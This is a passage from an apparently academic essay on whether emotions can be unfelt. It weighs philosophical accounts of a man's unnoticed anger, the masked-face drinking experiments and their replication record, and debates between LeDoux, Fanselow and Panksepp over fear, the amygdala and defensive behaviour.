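The most popular description is that Martin feels his anger but has not noticed it. Díaz attributes this explanation of unconscious emotions to Peter Goldie, Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, John Lambie and Anthony Marcel, and Whiting, among others. It relies on the distinction between phenomenal and reflective consciousness. Being angry feels like something to Martin, but he is not aware that he is angry. Ned Block gives a parallel from hearing. During an intense conversation, you suddenly realise that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Arguably you heard it all along but were too absorbed to notice. Martin may likewise have felt angry for two days but been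 too absorbed in his work to notice.

The philosopher Anthony Hatzimoysis also holds that emotions are always conscious, but he points to a different mistake, in which people may notice a feeling and put it in the wrong category. Díaz gives the example of someone who is uneasy about a deadline and blames the coffee. Martin may know that he feels hot, tense and impatient, and think that this is what being busy feels like. This explains his sincere denial without requiring him to overlook any feeling. It also fits the fact that some people find it unusually hard to identify their emotions, a trait known as alexithymia.

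Perhaps Martin has no emotion at the moment and is only disposed to be angry. Many theorists explain long-standing emotions, such as grudges, this way. The explanation does not fit Martin on Thursday, because the slammed doors and the fast pulse are events. It would fit Wednesday evening better, when he was at home, relaxed and thinking about something else.

The philosopher Michael Lacewing, whose work Tullmann discusses, lists several possible interpretations of such cases. In one, the person has unconscious beliefs and judgements but no emotion. On this interpretation, Martin has judged, without realising it, that Helen wronged him, and he treats her accordingly. Tullmann notes that this seems to be the right interpretation if emotions consist of conscious feelings. It would fit a man who quietly left Helen off an invitation while his pulse stayed at 60. But a judgement alone would not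 explain why Martin's jaw tightens, or why he slams a door when doing so does nothing to punish Helen. He is not in the state that James imagined, with limp muscles and a placid face, so "cold verdict" describes him poorly.

Lacewing also considers whether some parts of an emotion could be conscious and others not. Martin might feel his tight jaw but be unaware of the resentful thought behind it. This is close to Hatzimoysis's explanation, and a feeling theorist can accept it as long as what Martin feels is enough to count as anger.

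The remaining possibility is that Martin is angry but does not feel it. For Prinz, this would mean that Martin's brain is registering changes in his body that he does not consciously experience. Prinz then has to explain why this makes Martin angry when a runner, whose heart is also pounding, is not. Kriegel mentions an early version of this objection. In 1915, the physiologist Walter Cannon argued against James that the same changes in the internal organs can occur with or without emotion. Díaz avoids the problem by not defining emotion in terms of the body.

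Lacewing and Tullmann agree that a person can have an emotion without consciously feeling it, but they still call such emotions feelings. As Díaz reconstructs their reasoning, emotions affect behaviour through how they feel, and unconscious emotions affect behaviour, so there must be unconscious feelings. Díaz instead rejects the first premise. If Martin's anger makes him slam doors without his feeling it, then slamming doors does not depend on the feeling. Díaz's version is better because it explains the same behaviour without assuming unconscious feelings.

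### Díaz's objection and a reply

Díaz argues that neither the unnoticed-feeling explanation nor the dispositional one is adequate. The objection to the first starts from Block's drill. You didn't notice the noise because the conversation had captured your attention, and you heard it once you turned your attention to it. So, according to Díaz, if a person has a feeling but no access to it, something must be blocking that access. Distraction could explain why the driver in the river bed, who was busy braking and closing windows, didn't notice a feeling, but it cannot explain why someone who stops and looks for the feeling does not find it.

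In Díaz's example, a friend says something hurtful during a philosophical discussion and apologises. You accept the apology, and the conversation continues to be relaxed and enjoyable. Later the friend points out that you have been attacking every claim with unusual force ever since, and asks whether you are still hurt. You pause and find no bad feeling. Then the friend goes over what you have said, and you have to admit that you probably were a bit angry. Martin also paused before he answered, so the same objection applies to him.

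For readers who find the story implausible, Díaz cites an experiment that showed people faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces changed how much people drank but not how they said they felt. Whiting replies that the faces may have produced feelings too weak to report. Díaz answers that the effect on drinking was strong, which suggests that the emotions were not especially weak, and proposes repeating the experiment with a finer scale. Martin has been slamming doors, so weakness is not a promising explanation of his case anyway.

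A better reply to Díaz is that you may have felt the anger before you paused to look for it. When you look, you learn only what you feel at that moment. The anger may have flared each time your friend made a claim and died down when the friend stopped arguing and asked a kind question. You would then have to recall the earlier feelings, and people remember brief background feelings badly. Martin may likewise feel a burst of anger whenever he hears Helen's voice, and nothing while he talks to a sympathetic friend in the corridor.

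The same reply applies to another of Díaz's cases, an air force bombardier who, after an incident on one flight, fainted whenever his plane reached a certain altitude. He trembled, turned pale and breathed fast before he fainted, but in several psychiatric interviews he denied being afraid. Those interviews took place on the ground, so they are weak evidence about what he felt while flying.

Even without distraction, a feeling can stay hidden because a person is unable or unwilling to identify their emotions. Díaz accepts this, but thinks that in some cases we have good reason to rule it out. It is hard to rule out for Martin, who would like to think of himself as a generous colleague. The question also matters for so-called repressors, who report little anxiety while their bodies react like those of highly anxious people. In one study that Díaz cites, repressors reported as much anxiety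 as other people when the experimenters asked them to focus on their feelings.

Díaz points out that the repressors also did better than others at solving anagrams of negative words, a task that anxiety might affect. This suggests that they may not have experienced anxiety. But the result is a problem for both sides, because if anxiety normally impairs the task and did not do so here, the repressors lacked one of its effects and perhaps were not anxious in the functional sense either.

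A feeling theorist who can always reply that a feeling was brief, forgotten or misidentified will never have to accept a counterexample. Díaz reasonably insists that we should trust people to tell whether they feel good or bad when they have no motive to get it wrong. The timing reply is at least testable. If it is right, Martin should have been able to find the anger if someone had interrupted him at the moment he snapped at Helen. If he still could not, and kept failing on many such occasions, unfelt anger would become the better explanation.

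Díaz's other objection concerns long-standing emotions. We say that someone has admired a basketball player since 2001, even though the person felt no admiration for most of that time, including while asleep. Feeling theorists usually answer that this is only a disposition to feel admiration. Díaz objects that they cannot deny it is an emotion just because it is unfelt, since that assumes what they need to prove. Being a disposition does not set it apart from an emotional episode either, because an episode of fear also disposes people to have gloomy thoughts and urges to escape. Díaz prefers to distinguish active from inactive states, as we do with volcanoes.

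This is a good reason not to treat the dispositional view as obvious. But a feeling theorist can grant that inactive admiration is an emotion and still keep the main claim, that every *active* emotion is felt. Long-standing emotions do not threaten that claim, so the argument depends on cases like Martin's.

If feeling does not make Martin's state anger, something else must. Díaz proposes that emotions are attitudes, like beliefs and desires. Believing something means regarding it as true, desiring it means regarding it as a goal, and having an emotion about it means regarding it as relevant to what one wants. Emotions differ from one another in what the attitude is about. Fear, for example, concerns possibilities, while sadness concerns certainties. The proposal fits Martin, who wanted the project. But someone who calmly packs an umbrella also regards the forecast as relevant to their wish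 to stay dry. To exclude such cases, Díaz would probably have to add something like Frijda's control precedence.

### Kriegel's revised feeling theory

Kriegel accepts that some emotions are unconscious and involve no feeling, but he still holds that feeling explains what makes a state an emotion. On his theory, a state is anger because it stands in a certain relation, $R$, to the conscious feeling of anger. James's view is the special case in which $R$ is simply *having* that feeling. Martin's state could be anger without being felt, as long as it stood in $R$ to the conscious feeling of anger.

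Kriegel starts from the more general claim that a state is mental because of its relation to conscious experience. Being about something is not enough to make a state mental, because traffic signs and paintings are about things too. Playing a certain causal role does not seem to be enough either, since for any such role, some part of an ecosystem might play a matching one. If so, it would be natural for each kind of mental state to depend on its own kind of experience, and for emotions to depend on emotional feelings. He presents this as a reason to prefer the theory until someone offers a better account of the mental, not as a proof.

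The theory is incomplete until we know what $R$ is. One candidate is that the state could become a feeling, but Kriegel himself lists several problems with this proposal. Another is that Martin's state resembles felt anger in its causes and effects. That would make the theory almost a functional theory, with conscious anger serving mainly to pick out which causes and effects matter.

The two theories could still differ about creatures without any experience. If one of the unconscious aliens that Adolphs imagines had a state that worked exactly like anger, a functional theorist would call it anger. Kriegel could not call it anger if $R$ had to connect the state with feelings that the alien itself could have. If resemblance to *human* anger were enough, he could, but his feeling theory would then allow emotions in a creature that had never felt anything.

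## Affective reactions that people do not report feeling

Martin may have a motive to deny his anger, and nobody asked him how he felt at the moment he slammed a door. Psychologists can avoid both problems in a laboratory by provoking a mild reaction that nobody has a reason to hide and asking people straight away how they feel. They can also check whether the reaction changes what people do.

### Hidden faces and a lemon-lime drink

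Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, reported two experiments. In one, 39 students rated how thirsty they were and then judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Each face had a neutral expression and stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds. Just before it, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, and the neutral face masked it by replacing it. For the first eight trials, the hidden faces were also neutral, which gave a baseline. For the next eight, they were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the student's group.

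Each student then received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink and could pour and drink as much as they liked, without knowing that the experimenters were weighing it. Before getting the drink, some students rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt, and others gave these ratings afterwards.

The hidden faces had no significant effect on how much the students drank overall, but they did have one among thirsty students. The table shows the estimated amount drunk, in millilitres, by students whose thirst was one standard deviation above average, average, or one standard deviation below average.

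| Thirst | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 29 | 46 |
| Average | 23 | 27 | 32 |
| Low | 34 | 26 | 17 |

Only the effect in the top row was statistically significant. The thirsty students also poured about twice as much after happy faces (79 ml) as after angry ones (37 ml). Yet they did not report feeling better after happy faces. On a scale from −5 to 5, their estimated mood was lower after happy faces (1.70) than after angry ones (2.34), though the difference was not significant. When the experimenters repeated the procedure with the opposite expressions, the faces had no effect on drinking, perhaps because the students had got used to them.

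In the other experiment, 29 students took a single sip of the drink and rated it. They also rated their mood on 20 items such as "excited", "hostile" and "afraid". Those who rated the drink straight after seeing the faces would pay 37 cents for a can if the faces were happy and 19 cents if they were angry. Thirsty students also wanted more of the drink after happy faces, about half a cup rather than a sip or two. The faces did not significantly change how delicious or sweet the students found the drink, or any of their mood ratings.

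### The case for unconscious affect

Winkielman and Berridge conclude in *Unconscious Emotion* that affect can be "genuinely unconscious". The students reacted positively or negatively, depending on the face, and strongly enough to change what they did, but they could not report the reaction even when the experimenters asked them to attend to their feelings.

In an earlier series of studies, people rated Chinese characters more highly after hidden happy faces than after hidden angry ones, even when the experimenters had warned them that hidden pictures or background music might be influencing their feelings. Such warnings usually stop people from relying on a feeling, so perhaps the faces had produced no feeling. But the experimenters asked about mood only at the end, so people might have felt a brief change and forgotten it.

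Asking students about their mood straight after the faces should remove this doubt, but students who were asked then would pay about the same for the drink whether they had seen happy faces (33 cents) or angry ones (34 cents). The faces affected price only among students who rated their mood later. The reply to the memory objection therefore depends mainly on the pouring experiment, in which Winkielman and Berridge report that the faces affected drinking even among students who had rated their feelings first.

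Babies born without a cortex still make a pleased face at a sweet taste and a disgusted one at a bitter taste. This suggests that a basic positive or negative reaction needs only the lower parts of the brain. It does not show that the babies feel nothing, since researchers disagree about which parts of the brain are needed for feeling.

### Patients who react to what they cannot see

Damage to the visual cortex can leave people blind in part of their visual field even though their eyes work. Some still react to things in the blind part, an ability called blindsight. In *Unseen facial and bodily expressions trigger fast emotional reactions*, Tamietto, Castelli and colleagues (2009) tested two patients who had lost the visual cortex on one side of the brain. They showed pictures of emotional faces and bodies to the seeing or the blind side, and measured the patients' facial muscle activity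 and pupil size.

The unseen pictures produced faster facial reactions and wider pupils than the seen ones. The patients' faces reacted in much the same way to a bodily posture as to a facial expression, which suggests that they were responding to the emotion and not just copying a face. According to *Right Hemisphere Dominance for Unconscious Emotionally Salient Stimuli*, some patients responded faster to a face they could see when a fearful face was on their blind side, but not when a happy face was there.

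These patients were unaware of the picture, but they may still have been aware of a feeling. The review *Towards a comparative science of emotion* distinguishes unconscious perception from unconscious emotion and treats unconscious perception as much easier to demonstrate. An unseen stimulus can cause a felt reaction. In *Parietal somatosensory association cortex mediates affective blindsight*, Anders, Birbaumer and colleagues (2004) repeatedly paired a stimulus on the patients' blind side with something unpleasant. Afterwards, the patients reported more negative feelings when the stimulus appeared, although they could not see it.

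Winkielman and Berridge accept the distinction and cite similar cases in people with normal vision, so they measured mood as well as behaviour. We cannot tell from pupil and facial muscle responses alone whether Tamietto's patients felt anything.

*How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (Zhang and Winkielman, 2026) describes a study that used direct brain stimulation rather than hidden stimuli. Researchers stimulated the amygdala electrically and produced changes such as a faster heartbeat, faster breathing and sweating. Of the eight people who had these changes, only one reported fear. This is good evidence that the bodily changes typical of fear can occur without the feeling, though a fast heartbeat may be too little to count as an affective reaction.

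### Measuring the absence of a feeling

Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues (2012), in *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, doubt that the faces in the drink experiments were fully hidden. Winkielman and colleagues had checked by flashing a masked face, then showing two visible faces and asking which one had been flashed. Students in the pouring experiment chose correctly 51.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But the two faces in each pair had the same expression, so the test could not show whether students had glimpsed a smile. People did much better than chance when Sheila Murphy and Robert Zajonc, who published influential experiments with hidden faces in 1993, asked them to choose between different expressions.

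This undermines the claim that the students were unconscious of the faces, but it matters less for unfelt affect, since people can see a smile clearly without feeling any happier. In a later experiment, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*) showed some faces for 10 milliseconds and others for 200, long enough to be clearly visible. The two durations did not differ significantly in their effect on drinking, and neither changed reported mood.

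A different difficulty is that the same result can fit both views. In their own experiments, Shevrin and colleagues flashed pleasant and unpleasant words so briefly that their 55 participants could not tell whether anything had appeared. The words had no effect on how pleasant people said they felt. But people felt more powerful when the words changed from unpleasant to pleasant, and less powerful when they changed from pleasant to unpleasant. Shevrin, who believes that affect can be unconscious, and Panksepp, who believed that it cannot, agreed that either side could claim the result.

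A questionnaire about pleasantness and arousal would not have detected this change. The 20-item questionnaire in the drink study probably would have, because it included the item "strong". Students rated that item 2.10 after happy faces and 2.04 after angry ones.

The scales may still have missed a weak feeling, as Whiting suggests. Winkielman and colleagues, like Díaz, reply that the effect on drinking was too strong for a weak feeling to have caused it. This is not convincing, because pouring a little more of a free drink is easy, and a faint feeling might be enough to prompt it.

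The results also don't rule out a small change in mood. On the five-point scale, the positive items averaged 2.41 after happy faces and 2.44 after angry ones, with a standard error of about 0.07 for each. Happy faces could therefore have raised the true average by almost 0.2 points without the experiment detecting it. Mood and arousal ratings correlated in the pouring experiment, so students were probably not answering at random, but the correlation doesn't show how faint a feeling the scales could detect.

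Winkielman and Gogolushko call their own finding of no change in mood "very tentative". They say that supporting it would require much larger samples and a statistical test that can favour the absence of an effect. Researchers could also give people a faint feeling that they can report when asked carefully, and see whether the study's questionnaire detects it.

### Three routes from a face to a drink

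Suppose a dinner guest is hesitating over an unfamiliar drink and the host smiles. Zhang and Winkielman distinguish three ways in which the smile might lead the guest to take a sip. The guest may infer that it is fine to try the drink, as they would from a thumbs-up. The smile may put the guest in a better mood, which makes the drink more appealing. Or the smile may cause a positive reaction that affects the guest's behaviour without any feeling contributing to the effect. In this third case the guest may still feel happier, but the feeling does not lead to the sip.

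Different experiments can test for each route. If people use a face as information, its effect on them should depend on what it means. In one dice game, an android's expression showed the result of each throw. People smiled when they had won, whether they learned this from a teammate's smile or an opponent's frown.

If people are relying on a feeling, they should be able to discount it when they learn that it came from something irrelevant. In another experiment, participants whom researchers had made angry often rejected an unfair offer of $1 out of $10, but less often if they had been warned that their anger came from an earlier task. The warnings in the Chinese character studies had no such effect, which counts against the idea that people in those studies were relying on a feeling.

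The drink experiments did not vary what the faces meant, so inference is harder to rule out. Winkielman and colleagues argue that an inference should have affected the mood and taste ratings too, and that it would not explain why thirst mattered but hunger did not. But if students took a smile as encouragement to drink, it would matter most to those who were already thirsty, and it need not change their mood or the taste of the drink. The better argument is that students could not see the faces well enough to interpret them, but this depends on the disputed test of visibility.

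Another objection is that the faces changed the students' motivation, not their affect. After seeing happy faces, thirsty students wanted more of the drink, and students who rated it straight away were willing to pay more for it, but the faces did not make it taste better. *What is an unconscious emotion* (Berridge and Winkielman, 2003) argued for unconscious "liking", but this pattern looks more like "wanting", which Berridge distinguishes from "liking".

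Berridge answers a simpler version of the objection, that the faces merely aroused people. If that were all they did, angry faces should also have increased drinking, but thirsty students drank less after angry faces than after happy ones. This is a good reason to think that the reaction was positive or negative, but it does not show that the reaction was an unfelt pleasure. If affect is defined as positive or negative value, a change in how attractive the drink was still counts as affect, so the objection succeeds only against the claim about "liking".

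The students also told the experimenters that they wanted more, so they were aware of their wanting. Berridge gives a better example of hidden motivation. People addicted to cocaine will sometimes work for doses too small to give them any pleasure or arousal they can feel.

Zhang and Winkielman now suggest that the students may have consciously experienced the drink as better without feeling better themselves. This resembles the case of the woman who sees her sister in an angry light without noticing her own anger. If this is right, a feeling theorist could say that the affect was conscious and that the students mistook it for a quality of the drink. The higher prices fit this suggestion, but the unchanged taste ratings do not. Zhang and Winkielman leave open whether the faces changed anything in conscious perception.

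### The replication record

Murphy and Zajonc reported that hidden smiles and frowns changed how much people liked Chinese characters, but other researchers have had trouble repeating this. Kemps, Erauw and Vandierendonck (1996), in *The Affective Primacy Hypothesis*, found an effect only when the faces appeared for 30 milliseconds or more, and none at 4 milliseconds. Andrews, Lipp and colleagues (2011), in *No evidence for subliminal affective priming with emotional facial expression primes*, found no evidence that hidden happy and angry faces influenced judgements of pleasant and unpleasant words. Sato, Kubota and Toichi (2014), in *Enhanced subliminal emotional responses to dynamic facial expressions*, also say that photographs rarely produce strong effects, but they found stronger responses with moving faces.

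Replication Index's *unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021), a post on a blog about unreliable research, adds several of the blogger's own unpublished failures to replicate the result. It also casts doubt on the original finding, because only 16 people saw the hidden faces in Murphy and Zajonc's first experiment, yet all four main comparisons only just reached statistical significance, which would take a lot of luck.

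Other findings on priming, the influence of one stimulus on the response to a later one, have also been hard to reproduce. One famous study reported that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), large studies with plans registered in advance failed to reproduce such effects, and most of the theorists involved have given up this kind of research. The drink experiments differed in using faces, and Winkielman and colleagues predicted that thirst would matter. But the samples were small, and the effect on drinking appeared only in thirsty students.

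Winkielman and Gogolushko's follow-up gives the drinking result some support. Their 50 students drank about 37 grams after happy faces and 29 after angry ones, a much smaller difference than among thirsty students in 2005. Thirst increased the effect on drinking but not on pouring. In a second experiment, 48 students saw pictures of things such as dogs and guns, or the matching words. They drank more after positive pictures than after negative ones, but thirst made no difference, and the words tended to have the opposite effect.

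This work came from Winkielman's own laboratory, and the effect on drinking in the first experiment was only just significant. An effect of emotional pictures on drinking is plausible but not well established, and the role of thirst is less certain still. Zhang and Winkielman themselves say that strong claims about unconscious affect need careful replication. Researchers still disagree about whether people must be aware of a stimulus to process its affective meaning, the question of Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2025), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?*

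### Unfelt dislike and unfelt anger

Even if the drink experiments replicate, they are evidence only of unfelt positive or negative reactions. The angry faces put thirsty students off a drink, but nothing suggests the students became angry. According to *Taking gambles at face value*, people respond to such faces mainly as good or bad, and angry and fearful faces reduce preferences by similar amounts.

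Winkielman and Berridge acknowledge that they tested only liking and disliking. To establish unconscious emotion in the strongest sense, they would want evidence that hidden expressions of fear, anger, disgust and sadness cause different bodily reactions and behaviour without conscious experience.

Unfelt jealousy would require more than that, because a jealous man believes that a particular rival may take someone's affection from him, and hidden frowns could not give him that belief. Martin's supposed anger is likewise about Helen and the project he wanted to lead. In a closer test of his case, one person would insult a participant. Researchers would immediately ask whether the participant felt angry, then see whether the participant treated the insulter worse than anyone else. Treating the insulter worse while sincerely reporting no anger would be much better evidence of unfelt anger than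 drinking less lemonade.

Ortony and colleagues could accept the drink results as cases of proto-affect and still hold that emotions involve feeling. The results count more strongly against the view that all affect must be felt.

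## Defensive behaviour and the feeling of fear

The experiments with hidden faces produced small effects that other researchers have had trouble repeating. Researchers who study fear in rats work with a strong and reliable reaction but cannot ask a rat how it feels.

### A tone and a shock

In a typical experiment, a researcher plays a tone to a rat and gives it a mild electric shock as the tone ends. After a few repetitions, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate. Psychologists called this procedure "fear conditioning".

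In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) recalls that he was not particularly interested in fear when he took up the procedure. He wanted to trace an emotional reaction through the brain, from the sense organs to the muscles. He and a few others found that signals about the tone reach the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, where the connections between neurons change when a shock follows the tone. The lateral nucleus then activates the central nucleus, which sets off the freezing and the bodily changes.

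Whether the rat is afraid depends partly on what "fear" means, and scientists have used the word in conflicting ways. According to *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* (2022), Darwin used "fear" to mean a state of mind. The behaviourists, who wanted to keep consciousness out of psychology, used it to mean whatever connects a threat with a defensive reaction. Later researchers took this connection to be a state of the brain. When they wrote that the amygdala produces fear, many readers thought the researchers had found the source of the feeling.

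LeDoux says that people often introduced him at lectures as the man who had discovered that the amygdala was the source of fear, although he had argued since the 1990s that the amygdala works unconsciously. So his recent change of mind was mostly about which words to use.

### LeDoux's two systems

LeDoux thinks that a threat has two separate effects on the brain, one leading to defensive reactions and the other to the feeling of fear. Suppose a walker comes across a snake at her feet:

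1. Signals from her eyes go to the amygdala and to the visual cortex in parallel, and may reach the amygdala first.
2. The amygdala makes her freeze, speeds up her heart and makes her brain more alert. She is not conscious of this processing.
3. Her cortex identifies the snake and draws on memories, including what she knows about snakes, about herself and about being afraid.
4. Her brain combines these memories with the signals from her racing heart to form a model of the situation, still unconsciously.
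5. Areas at the front of the cortex represent this model again, and she experiences herself as being in danger. Only this experience is fear.

LeDoux therefore calls the amygdala circuit a "defensive survival circuit" and the laboratory procedure "threat conditioning". He would say that the rat's freezing does not show whether the rat is afraid.

He points out that even bacteria move away from harmful chemicals, and nobody thinks they do it out of fear. So defence does not require feeling, but a rat could still feel something when it defends itself. He also argues that no single innate circuit could produce all human fears, because people fear starvation, unemployment and death as well as predators. That is a good reason to think that interpretation matters in human fear, but it is weaker evidence about a simpler fear of predators, which might not need the same interpretation.

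### Awareness of oneself in danger

LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, explain the last step with a general theory of consciousness. According to higher-order theories, someone consciously sees a strawberry only if their brain represents it in the visual cortex and also represents that representation.

LeDoux and Brown revise the theory because some people with severe damage to the visual cortex have vivid visual hallucinations. These people seem to experience seeing with little or nothing in the visual cortex to represent. LeDoux and Brown conclude that the material for a conscious experience can also come from elsewhere, such as memory. Fear can likewise occur without amygdala activity, as it may when someone lies in bed thinking about death.

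They also require the experience to include the self. A walker aware only that the situation was dangerous would not be afraid until she was aware that *she* was in danger. People can fear for a child or a stranger, but only because they identify or empathise with them.

They conclude that "emotions can never be unconscious", and that people cannot be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling. If so, Martin was not angry when he slammed the doors, because he was not aware of being angry. Their theory is stricter than the feeling theory has to be. Whiting, for example, requires only that Martin experience his anger, not that he notice it.

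Bonn (2017), in *The Affective Core of the Self*, objects that small children and people with dementia may have experiences they cannot describe or remember. LeDoux and Brown reply that it is hard to imagine an experience that the person having it cannot access, and harder to test for one. They are right that such experiences are hard to test for, but that does not show that none exist. LeDoux himself says that experience and verbal report depend on different brain circuits, so reports can be wrong.

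A 2026 review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* raises a more basic problem. LeDoux treats consciousness as something more than cognition, but if consciousness is only representing mental contents again, it could just be more cognition. In the snake example, it is unclear why the representation in step 5 should feel like anything when the one in step 4 does not.

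### Panic without an amygdala

LeDoux and Brown cite four kinds of evidence that defensive reactions and felt fear come from different circuits. People's reports of how afraid they are correlate poorly with their behaviour and bodily reactions. Hidden threats can activate the amygdala and cause bodily reactions in people who report no fear, even when experimenters ask them to examine their feelings. Patients with blindsight also react to threats they cannot see. The fourth kind comes from people who have lost the amygdala.

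The best known of these patients is a woman called SM. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Researchers showed her snakes, spiders and horror films and took her to a haunted house, and she never reported more than minimal fear. Someone had also once held her up at knifepoint without frightening her.

In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) tested SM and two other patients, identical twins with the same disease. Each took a breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. In *Extreme fear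 experienced without the amygdala*, Jarrett (2013) reports that SM called it the worst feeling she had ever had. The patients panicked again when the researchers repeated the test, but stayed calm when they breathed ordinary air.

All three patients with amygdala damage panicked, compared with only three of 12 healthy volunteers. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that an intact amygdala may normally inhibit panic. This is possible, but the numbers are very small. If the damage made no difference, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance that the six people who panicked would include all three patients. Two of the patients were also twins, who might share a sensitivity to carbon dioxide unrelated to the damage.

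The patients also differed from the healthy volunteers before the test. As they waited for the gas, many of the volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up. The patients did neither, even though the carbon dioxide would soon terrify them. The amygdala therefore seems to matter for reacting to the prospect of harm from outside the body, but people can panic without it when the threat comes from inside.

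Carbon dioxide affects the brain as well as the lungs and the blood, so it was unclear what had set off the panic. Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, gave the twins isoproterenol, a drug like adrenaline that acts mainly outside the brain. Both became anxious, but only one had a panic attack, compared with four of 15 healthy women. The twin who panicked rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10. Her sister rated hers 0, although the sister's heart had responded to the drug much as other women's did. With only two patients, this only hints that panic depends on feeling unable to breathe and not just on a fast heartbeat.

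These studies refute the popular idea that the amygdala is the brain's only source of fear. But they do not separate the feeling of fear from defensive behaviour, because the patients who felt panic also gasped and struggled. Jarrett asks how people who had hardly ever been afraid could know that this was fear. SM uses words for fear appropriately in conversation and can recognise the emotion in others, so she probably understood what she was describing, and her behaviour fitted the description.

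### One source for defence and feeling

Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, argue that one "central fear generator" produces the behaviour, bodily changes and feeling of fear. The amygdala is a major part of this generator, but not all of it. The generator acts through separate pathways, so damage can remove one reaction and leave another. For example, damage to the hypothalamus can disrupt a rat's bodily response to a threat without stopping it from freezing, and damage to the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, can do the reverse.

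Fanselow and Pennington also distinguish stages of defence. Anxiety occurs when a threat is possible, fear when it is closer and panic when it is almost upon the animal. They link the amygdala mainly to the fear stage and the periaqueductal grey to the panic stage. This would explain why SM could panic when she could not breathe but was not afraid of a snake.

Her lack of fear at the snake is harder for LeDoux and Brown to explain. They predict that damage to a defensive circuit will "mute but not eliminate" the feeling of fear. SM knew what fear was and presumably knew that a knife could kill her, so her cortex had much of what it needed to assemble the feeling. Yet she felt little or no fear. LeDoux and Brown could reply that she lacked the alertness and bodily signals that the amygdala normally supplies. If so, the amygdala's contribution seems close to essential for threats of this kind.

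Hidden threats can cause bodily reactions without reported fear, which seems to support LeDoux's view that separate systems produce the reaction and the feeling. Fanselow and Pennington answer that the feeling may need a stronger signal from the generator than the bodily reaction does, so a faint threat could make someone sweat without frightening them. They add that if the two systems were independent, people should also sometimes feel fear with no change in body or behaviour, and they know of no such cases.

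LeDoux and Brown suggest that existential dread need not engage the defensive circuits at all, but they give no measurements. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* (2014) reports that people who inhaled carbon dioxide could feel anxious without showing the defensive reactions that the amygdala coordinates. But their bodies responded in other ways, so the result shows only that feeling can occur without one kind of defensive reaction.

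Fanselow and Pennington also object that LeDoux's view would make both animal experiments and bodily measurements in people useless for studying fear. This would be inconvenient, but it would not make his view false. They also overstate his view. LeDoux thinks the defensive circuits influence how people feel, so measuring those circuits could still be informative, though it would not measure fear itself.

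### What the drug record shows

Companies usually test candidate anxiety drugs by giving them to rodents and watching whether the animals become less timid. LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine argue that this method tests the wrong system, because a drug can reduce an animal's defensive behaviour without relieving a patient's feeling of anxiety.

LeDoux reports that promising drugs often failed in human trials and that companies have cut back their research. He and Pine cite drugs that block the receptors for corticotropin-releasing hormone, which is involved in stress. These drugs reduced defensive reactions in animals but did little for patients.

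This supports the two-system view less than it appears to. The support would be stronger if the drugs had reduced patients' avoidance and bodily symptoms but left them feeling anxious, as LeDoux predicts. A general failure to help could also mean that the drugs act differently in rats and people, or that a timid rat is a poor model of a patient with an anxiety disorder.

Research on carbon dioxide shows a difference between species. John Wemmie, the senior scientist on the Iowa study, had found that the amygdala in mice can detect carbon dioxide directly and produce fear. He expected the same in people and was surprised when the patients panicked. The finding in mice did not hold even for people's behaviour, so a split between behaviour and feeling cannot explain the mismatch.

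The successes of animal tests can also be interpreted in more than one way. Fanselow and Pennington say that these tests correctly predicted that benzodiazepines would reduce human anxiety, and that D-cycloserine would improve exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear. LeDoux accepts that some drugs bring relief but questions how they work. Benzodiazepines may dull emotion in general, or a patient may feel better because her heart has stopped pounding.

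LeDoux may be right about the mechanism, but the tests still predicted something useful about how patients would feel. The record therefore counts against both assuming that a calmer rat means a calmer patient and dismissing animal tests altogether. A better way to decide between the theories would be to measure avoidance, bodily arousal and felt anxiety separately in the same patients. LeDoux should expect some drugs to improve avoidance and arousal but not felt anxiety. Fanselow and Pennington should expect all three to improve together when a drug acts on the generator, but only one to improve when it acts on a single pathway. They recommend measuring several reactions at once.

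Adolphs agrees with Fanselow on animal testing but accepts that LeDoux is partly right. If a drug gets a depressed man out of bed but he says he feels as bad as ever, it has done some good but failed at one of its main purposes.

### Panksepp: feelings from deep in the brain

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who worked with Shevrin on the hidden-word experiments, thought that the feeling of fear itself comes from structures deep in the brain that all mammals share, which he called the FEAR system. In his view, the cortex lets people reflect on their fear and describe it, but the feeling exists before they do so. He therefore thought that the rat that freezes feels afraid, though it cannot think about its fear.

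Bonn defends this view by citing decades of Panksepp's research on the similarities between emotional circuits in different mammals. These similarities support his conclusion about rats only if the circuits produce feelings in people, which LeDoux and Brown doubt. When surgeons stimulate the human amygdala, patients give vague reports, and they might only be interpreting arousal from the stimulation as fear. The study in which only one of eight people with a bodily reaction reported fear also makes it unlikely that amygdala activity is enough to produce the feeling, although Panksepp's circuit extends beyond the amygdala.

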